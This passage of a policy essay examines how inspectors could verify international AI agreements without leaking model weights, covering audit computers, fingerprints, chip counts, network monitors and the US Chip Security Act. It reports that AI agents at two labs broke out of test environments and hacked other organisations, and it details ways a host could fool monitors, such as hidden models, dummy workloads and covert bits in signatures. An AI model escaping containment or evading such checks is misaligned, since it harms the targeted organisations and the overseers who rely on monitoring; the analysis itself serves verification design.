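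The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This rule makes sense because a company that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them. But the company would also use those logs to discover that someone had copied the weights. At Magna and Votkinsk, the hosts' escorts could watch the inspectors at work. Under the European rule, a company might have to let evaluators in without monitoring their work. It could still measure how much data leaves the building, without reading it, if the Commission accepted that this was not a forbidden log.

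The Commission can appoint outside experts, who must keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security. It can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. Before appointing an expert, it must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not list ties to governments or intelligence agencies among the factors to consider, so it protects the evaluation better against a competitor's employee than against a spy. A company may object to an expert's qualifications or independence, but the Commission decides. The United States, however, insisted on a right to reject individual chemical weapons inspectors on security grounds.

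The Commission almost immediately had a reason to consider using its powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, and both replied. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So in this case the Commission had apparently not yet tested its legal right to American weights, which is the broadest that any foreign inspector has.

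The AI Act may not cover the models that matter most. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, a company could keep inspectors away from its most advanced and secret models by not releasing them.

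Legal power has not always brought quick access either. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

The AI Office is also considering placing evaluators inside companies for long periods, with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a January 2027 workshop on these "embedded" evaluations. The organisers ask whether evaluators should see unreleased models and training data, what they could publish, and whether individuals should rotate or wait before taking another job. American officials feared that the Soviets would recruit long-term inspectors at Votkinsk, and an AI company could openly offer evaluators better-paid jobs.

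### Where Washington and the laboratories stood in late 2026

After the October reversal, the US government no longer objected to American developers sharing new models with the British institute before release. It was less favourable to international bodies. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. He had also repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. But on 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times took this and the reversal on Britain as signs of a softer position.

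None of this is a policy on treaty inspectors. The reversal restored a voluntary arrangement with an ally, and a duty to report incidents does not give anyone access to a laboratory. The White House hesitated over British testers, so it would probably object much more strongly to Chinese inspectors or to an international agency with Chinese staff, especially if they wanted access to the weights.

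The leading laboratories had let British officials test their models for several years, though no law required it. When the White House asked them to stop, they did not object, according to Politico reporting cited by Kommersant. That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier", meaning slow the development of the most advanced AI. A company can support government limits on AI and still keep a model from a foreign government. The companies' conduct suggests that they will cooperate with foreign testers on terms they can negotiate, but will follow Washington if it objects. It provides little evidence about whether they would let a foreign inspector handle their weights.

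### Information barriers, from warheads to models

Several proposals would let inspectors check a model without giving them the weights. The idea comes from nuclear disarmament. A warhead gives off radiation that reveals its materials and some of its design. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, inspectors need to measure that radiation, but the owner cannot let them see the measurement.

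An information barrier puts the measurement inside a box. A detector records the radiation, and a simple computer compares it with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The box then lights a green or red lamp, which is all the inspectors see. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, but never used it in regular inspections. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

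The host fears that the box secretly stores the measurement, much as Soviet officials objected to the data tapes of the CargoScan X-ray machine. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green whatever it measures. It helps to use electronics simple enough for both sides to examine. The engineers can also build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle.

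AI makes both parts of this harder. A computer that can run a large model contains chips with many billions of transistors, and dismantling one will not easily show that another can be trusted. Baker and colleagues list checking a chip's physical layout against its published design as an unsolved problem. A threshold is also harder to agree on, because a limit on plutonium can be stated as a mass, while the same AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors would therefore have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. They add that AI abilities change every six to 24 months, so a test that both sides accept one year may be out of date the next.

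### Fingerprints

The simplest proposal uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the string, which is why people call it a fingerprint. The trillion-weight file is about 31 billion times as long as its fingerprint, so nobody could rebuild the model from the fingerprint.

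When B's laboratory declares its model, a computer calculates the fingerprint and A's inspectors write it down. Months later they visit one of B's data centres, where a computer calculates the fingerprint of the model in use. If the two match, the files are the same.

Fingerprints reveal a little about B's operations. They show A which of B's data centres run the same model and when B updates it, so a long series of them would show how fast B's laboratory releases new versions. If A's intelligence service had bought what it hoped was a stolen copy of B's model, it could also use a fingerprint to check whether the copy was genuine.

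The bigger weakness is that B could show inspectors the declared file while its chips run another. To catch this, inspectors can pick some of the answers that the data centre has produced, run the same questions through the declared model and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the answers came from a hidden model, 300 random checks would all miss it only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

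This method has the same limitation as random selection in the British exercises of 1990. If a state uses a hidden model for one answer in a million, 300 checks will probably miss it, and one answer may be enough to design a pathogen. The inspectors also need a complete record of the traffic from which to choose answers, which requires monitoring equipment on the data centre's network.

Even without cheating, a model can give a slightly different answer the second time, because chips may carry out the same sums in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation. If inspectors accept small differences instead, someone may be able to cheat without exceeding the tolerance.

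### An isolated audit computer

Someone still has to run the declared model on the chosen questions, and that requires the weights. One solution is a computer in a sealed room at B's site, with both sides guarding the room. B loads the weights, and A loads its test questions. The computer runs a program that both sides have examined in advance, then produces a signed message containing only "pass" or "fail". B reads the message before it leaves the room, and both sides then watch the memory being erased or destroyed.

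This arrangement would protect B's secrets and also A's questions, which B could otherwise use to prepare the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version called confidential computing that already works on recent chips. The developer supplies a private model, the evaluator supplies private tests, and each learns only the final result. The board warns that this would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount, so the more cautious designs add walls, guards and a computer whose only outside connection is for sending the verdict.

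Verdicts alone could let a dishonest inspector steal small secrets, but not a whole model in any practical amount of time. If A designed each test so that "pass" or "fail" disclosed one bit of the weights, extracting the whole model would take about 2.2 million years, even at 10,000 verdicts a day. But if the computer also held a 256-bit encryption key, 256 well-chosen verdicts could reveal it. A single honest verdict can be sensitive too. If a military model fails a test for dangerous hacking skills, A learns something about B's ability to attack computer networks.

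B can reduce the leak by limiting the number of verdicts and combining many questions into each one. It would also have to block other signals from the computer, such as a fraction-of-a-second delay in some verdicts. But the less the computer reveals, the less A can do with a bad result. If the model fails, A will want to know which questions it failed and how badly, and B may say that the test was faulty. Settling the dispute would require a closer look, so the two governments would have to negotiate access again, as they would in a challenge inspection.

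These designs are mostly untested against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified, but they report that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not undergone serious attempts to break them. They say the small, jointly secured computing clusters that an audit would need still have to be built. They expect that cheats could probably evade the technical checks until there is substantial progress. Inspectors could use whistleblowers and staff interviews sooner, but the value of these sources depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

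### A jointly verified data centre

A larger version of the audit computer would be on neutral ground. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests data centres that rival states build and guard together, where they could run sensitive computations without exposing national secrets. Harack and colleagues propose combining a mutually verified data centre with simple monitoring devices in ordinary ones. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that spies and armies will use the inspected AI systems and that future treaties may cover those uses too.

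B would find it harder to rig the result in a building on neutral ground, where neither state would control the whole site, than in a room on its own territory. But B would have to send its weights there, and an attacker who broke in might find models from several countries. Even without a break-in, each state would learn roughly how large the others' models were and how often they were tested.

Building a data centre with a rival would itself be an opportunity for espionage, as building UNSCOM's camera relays reportedly was. Each side would have to examine everything from the wiring to the chips, and much of the equipment would come from a few suppliers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a state that suspected TSMC could not easily buy from another supplier.

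Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. The experts whose views the UN board collected disagreed more widely about building verification into hardware, with answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. These forecasts concern only the technology. Even with a working data centre, governments would still have to be willing to send it their most valuable models.

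### Who should inspect

The choice of inspector determines which governments could benefit from a leak. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of past arms control agreements to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and international institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9 per cent. Under treaties with more members, international institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases.

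The pattern makes practical sense, since two governments can arrange visits to each other more easily than a hundred can. But the figures only cover what governments agreed to, not whether it worked or how many secrets escaped. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties also did not rely on an institution's inspectors. And the treaties dealt mostly with physical things, which an inspector could not copy in 13 minutes.

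If the United States and China inspected each other, each would know which foreign government had seen its models. Each would also have inspectors in the other's laboratories, which might discourage abuse. But the inspectors would openly work for the rival with the most to gain from the weights, and the exchange would be uneven if one country's models were much better. The agreement would depend heavily on the audit computer, because neither side could trust the other's promises of confidentiality.

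Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new agency modelled on the OPCW, whose roughly 100 inspectors are international civil servants. The new agency's findings would be harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because states have been very reluctant to accuse each other under existing treaties.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give such an agency much greater access to models. It would ban the largest training runs and let the agency demand checkpoints from medium-sized ones, including the finished model. When agency staff examine training data, the draft requires supervision, logs and protection against copying. For checkpoints, it says only that the agency will maintain robust security and keep declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. An agency that collected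 models from every member would be an obvious target for all of their intelligence services. The draft's ban on training at the scale of today's leading models would limit the damage from a leak, but its security rules would be inadequate for an agreement that allowed such training.

The draft also makes challenge inspections harder to start than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A majority of the agency's 15-member council would have to approve each one, whereas the OPCW's council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it. Requiring a majority would protect a laboratory from malicious requests, but a suspect with enough allies on the council could avoid inspection.

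Giving the job to an existing body would save time. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and governments are used to trusting it with confidential declarations. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 of its methods with possible equivalents for AI and found some that would transfer, such as collecting public information and inviting voluntary reports. But neither would show whether a laboratory was running the declared model, and many of the agency's other methods rely on measuring nuclear material. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving the IAEA this extra task.

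The British institute has the technical staff that the IAEA lacks, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. But China might not consider the institute neutral, because Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States.

Any inspection agency will have to compete with AI companies for staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An agency could copy UNMOVIC's rule of putting most inspectors on its own payroll, but it might struggle to fill the posts at IAEA or OPCW salaries. It would then have to borrow experts from governments or AI companies, and the host would again have to wonder whom the inspectors really worked for.

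## Chip data and monitoring equipment in data centres

Inspectors would need to know about the chips that train and run a model even if they had no access to its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that any agreement track chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to find and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would record how many chips of each type a data centre holds, their serial numbers, the electricity they use, the cables between them and every chip that enters or leaves the building, and a rival's intelligence service could use nearly all of this information.

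### What a chip count discloses

Suppose countries A and B agree to limit the size of training runs. B declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40 per cent of their top speed. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they can perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

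A's analysts can use this to estimate how large a model B could train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. Another is to use about 20 tokens per weight. By these rules, B could train a model with about 1.6 trillion weights on about 32 trillion tokens.

The estimate does not depend much on the assumed speed, rising from 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations at 30 per cent to 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50 per cent. It is much harder to judge from a chip count how good the model would be, because a laboratory with better training methods gets more out of the same number of operations.

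The chip count also shows how many copies of a model could run at once on B's chips. If 16 chips can hold a trillion-weight model, 100,000 can hold 6,250 copies. If the model is good at finding flaws in computer systems, the count gives A some idea of how large a cyberattack B could mount.

Managed access helps little here. At the missile plant, B could cover a machine tool because the inspectors did not need to see it. Under a limit on training, the number of chips is secret, but inspectors need to know it to check compliance.

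Inspectors may also have to visit many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheat to spread a large training run over several data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips in each, so monitoring only the biggest buildings might not be enough. Inspectors could see other work at each extra site they visit.

### Serial numbers, electricity and cables

During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. The same method works for chips if the maker numbers them consecutively from one. If inspectors see a random sample of k chips and the highest serial number is m, the total number made is approximately:

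m + m/k − 1

Suppose B makes its own chips and has declared 300,000 of them. Inspectors note 100 serial numbers, the highest of which is 495,000. The formula gives a total of about 500,000, so about 200,000 chips are undeclared. If the agreement covers every chip, A may have found a violation. If it exempts military data centres, A may have learned roughly how many chips B's armed forces have. B could prevent this by giving its chips random identity numbers, but hidden chips would then be harder to detect.

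Someone who never enters the hall can estimate the number of chips from the data centre's electricity use. An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Training tends to use power steadily for weeks, while the power used to serve customers rises and falls during the day. A could guess from an hourly record when B started and finished a training run, and when a new model might appear.

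Power records are less useful for catching cheats. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably find it difficult to tell from power use alone what chips are doing if a well-resourced state wanted to mislead them. B could, for example, run pointless calculations to disguise its pattern of power use. Inspectors may therefore learn more from the records of an honest host than from those of a dishonest one.

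Cables show which chips can work together, and Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting these connections to restrict what a data centre can do. The host would keep fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but allow only slow connections between groups. Text for customers would still get through, but the far larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training would not. Inspectors would need to enter the building and monitor the chips, but they would not need to see any code. Similarly, Soviet inspectors at Magna measured large loads at the gate without seeing how the factory made rocket motors.

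### What a saboteur could learn

Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its electrical substation, so its location is rarely much of a secret, but the inside is harder to see. A floor plan might show which substation supplies which hall, where the cooling pumps are and where the network cables enter. A saboteur with that plan could stop thousands of chips without going near them, and an air force could choose the smallest part of the building it needed to hit.

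The US government takes this risk seriously even for pictures taken from outside. The State Department sanctioned four entities for supplying satellite images that it said enabled Iranian strikes on American forces in the Middle East, according to VOA, the government's international broadcaster. Those images showed military facilities, but a data centre that runs military AI could become a target for the same reasons.

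B can limit what inspectors learn by leading them along a fixed route and covering the labels on electrical panels. But to rule out a hidden hall, inspectors need to know the floor plan and the total power supply, which is also the information a saboteur would most want.

### The Ding case

Details of how the chips and networks work would interest a commercial competitor more than a military. An American prosecution gives some idea of their value. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

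While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

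In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. Chhabria called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

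Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). That article gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with Ding. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

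The case shows that someone expected such files to help raise money, but it does not establish what they were worth. The restitution would have bought about six H100 chips at 2025 prices, so it is a poor measure of the value of a supercomputer design. None of these accounts describes anyone building a working supercomputer from the files.

Ding was also an employee with access to Google's network, and an inspector who only counted chips would see nothing comparable to what he saw. The engineers who designed the monitoring equipment might see more, because they would have to know how a network's cards and connections work to attach a monitor to it. The secrets Ding took included information about Google's network cards.

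### The proposed equipment

Inspectors could count chips by hand and set up cameras without waiting for new technology. Machines would reduce the number of visits and record what happens between them. The main proposals differ in how much they would expose:

| Equipment | What it checks | What the host might fear | What the inspectors might fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and scanners at the gate | Whether chips leave or arrive | A record of staff, deliveries and unrelated equipment | A hidden exit or false pictures |
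| Tamper seals | Whether anyone has opened a rack or device | Little, if the seal has no electronics | A copied seal |
| Power sensors | How hard the chips are working | A record of when training runs start and end | False readings or dummy calculations |
| Network monitors | What data pass between chips | Theft of weights, training data or code | Connections that bypass the monitor |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where a chip is | Tracking, or a hidden means of control | A stolen key that lets another device answer for the chip |
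| Secure processors attached to chips | What is in a chip's memory and which chips it can connect to | Theft of weights, or sabotage | Tampering with the processor |

Baker and colleagues point out that sensors and some network monitors could go onto chips that data centres already have. Functions built into the chips could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. But states would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

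Power sensors would be most useful as part of what researchers call compute accounting, in which the host lists every job its chips have done, inspectors check a sample of the jobs on an audit computer, and both sides work out how much chip time remains unexplained. In the example above, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 205 million, the remaining 11 million are enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That gap could be acceptable under an agreement that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, though the gaps at several data centres might add up to a violation. To keep the gap this small, B must account for 95 per cent of its chips' time, including time spent on commercial and perhaps military work.

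A location check uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals move through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes two milliseconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than:

200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometres

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a company in Singapore and checks its location by timing its replies to a server there. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. However, a smuggler who extracted the chip's key could use it to answer from another device in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. An advantage for honest owners is that the check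 need reveal only the chip's general area, not the building.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

A and B each have to worry about a monitor that the other builds for B's data centre. A could hide a transmitter in it, as reportedly happened with the camera relays in Iraq, and B could design it to report that all is well. The information barriers for nuclear warheads had the same problem, but an AI monitor would be far more complicated and might be connected to a network all day.

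Measures that protect one side can make the other more suspicious. When A monitors B, A wants the device sealed so that B cannot alter it after installation, but B wants to open it because B cannot otherwise know what is inside.

The host also has to consider sabotage. In one design that Scher and Thiergart describe, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that may destroy the chip if it detects tampering. A fault, or an enemy who learned how to trigger the mechanism, could destroy valuable equipment. Baker and colleagues advise caution about monitors that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

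### Joint design, random choice and readable reports

A and B could design the monitor together and publish the plans, so that neither has to trust the other's engineers. But the simple electronics that suit a warhead detector may be too slow for the data passing between AI chips. Even if the design is perfect, the factory might not follow it, and any weakness one side's engineers slipped into the plans would be in every unit.

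Random selection can expose a factory that tampers with some of the units. Suppose B's data centre needs 1,000 network monitors and A's factory makes 1,050. B's engineers choose 50 at random and take them apart. If A has put transmitters in 100 monitors, B will almost certainly pick at least one. If A has altered ten, the chance falls to about 39 per cent, and if it has altered only one, to about 5 per cent.

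A would not know where a single altered monitor would end up, because B decides where each one goes. It might be in a hall that handles nothing important. The method works badly if one monitor can cover everything, or if B's engineers open an altered unit and fail to recognise the alteration.

A needs a similar test to check that B has not altered the monitors since installing them. It could pick a few at random from the data centre and take them home to examine. But the monitors have been collecting data on B's chips, so B will want to erase their memories before they leave, which may destroy evidence of tampering. Examining them in a guarded room on B's territory might satisfy both sides, though A could not use its own laboratory. New software could also alter the monitors after they pass the test, so both sides would have to approve each update.

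The host can protect itself further by requiring every report from the monitor to pass through the host's own computer in a format the host can read. The monitor signs each report digitally, so the inspecting side can detect any change the host makes to the text. The host can hold a report for an hour to check it before sending it on, and can put the monitor in a metal box to block radio signals. A short, readable report reveals much less than stored data like CargoScan's tapes.

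Even a short report from a monitor can leak secrets, because some digital signature methods allow information to be hidden in the signature, which looks like a string of random characters. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 server halls. To prevent this, the two sides can choose a method that permits only one valid signature for each report, and can fix the length and timing of the messages. They would still have to verify that the monitor uses the agreed method.

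Together these remedies would make it much harder to steal a model's weights through a monitor, but they would protect small secrets, such as the date of a training run, less well. Like the audit computers, they are largely untested against a determined state.

### China's questions to Nvidia

These fears already affect trade in AI chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said it had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to enter or control a device. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was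 mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips had "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely.

Nvidia could not easily prove this, because no customer can check tens of billions of transistors. China may have been frightened, or it may have wanted a reason to steer Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, or both. Its public behaviour would have looked much the same in each case.

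American statements have not made Nvidia's denial easier to believe. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed computer chips, said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that independent experts agreed. That December Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

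In November 2026 Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking Congress was considering. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In March Nvidia's trade association had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

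None of this shows that Nvidia has hidden anything in its chips. A monitoring tool that customers run on their own chips is different from a secret function that serves a foreign government. But a Chinese official who reads that Nvidia could easily add tracking will find it harder to be sure that the company has not done so.

### American bills on chip location

The bill that Foster and Nvidia discussed is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. It would require exporters to use some method of checking whether chips have gone where they should not. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and signals to a trusted server. It also let the Secretary of Commerce approve other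 methods.

Critics say a location check could itself give attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the requirement could make American chips, and the systems that rely on them, less secure. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft would oblige the Secretary to ensure that the checks did not create weaknesses attackers could exploit. That is a sensible requirement, but foreign buyers would have to rely on the Secretary's assurance that it had been met.

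The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says that it explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". On its own, that clause would not stop a company from adding one or a later law from requiring one. Foster plans to propose such a law in 2027. Operating an advanced chip would require a licence, and the chip could not connect until someone had verified it. If Washington withdrew a foreign owner's licence, the owner might see little difference between this system and a kill switch.

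The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us records a vote of 42 to 0. In July the bill was expected to be included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to a report reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

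Lawmakers were still negotiating in late 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he supported a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Committee members wanted the bills included in the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year.

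Even if the Chip Security Act passes in December, location checks may not follow quickly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, compares the committee's text with the original. The Commerce Department would now have a year to require the first checks, instead of 180 days, and stronger ones might take about four years. The department could choose any of the listed methods, so it might never require a signal from the chip. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at very short notice, so companies could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

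The text also allows the department to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this to be compulsory because the record could later help verify a treaty. The record would also let the American government estimate how much computing power each of its customers, including allies, has.

The requirement applies only to chips in foreign countries. American auditors might therefore count chips in a data centre in Singapore or Abu Dhabi, but the bill would not give those countries a right to inspect American data centres.
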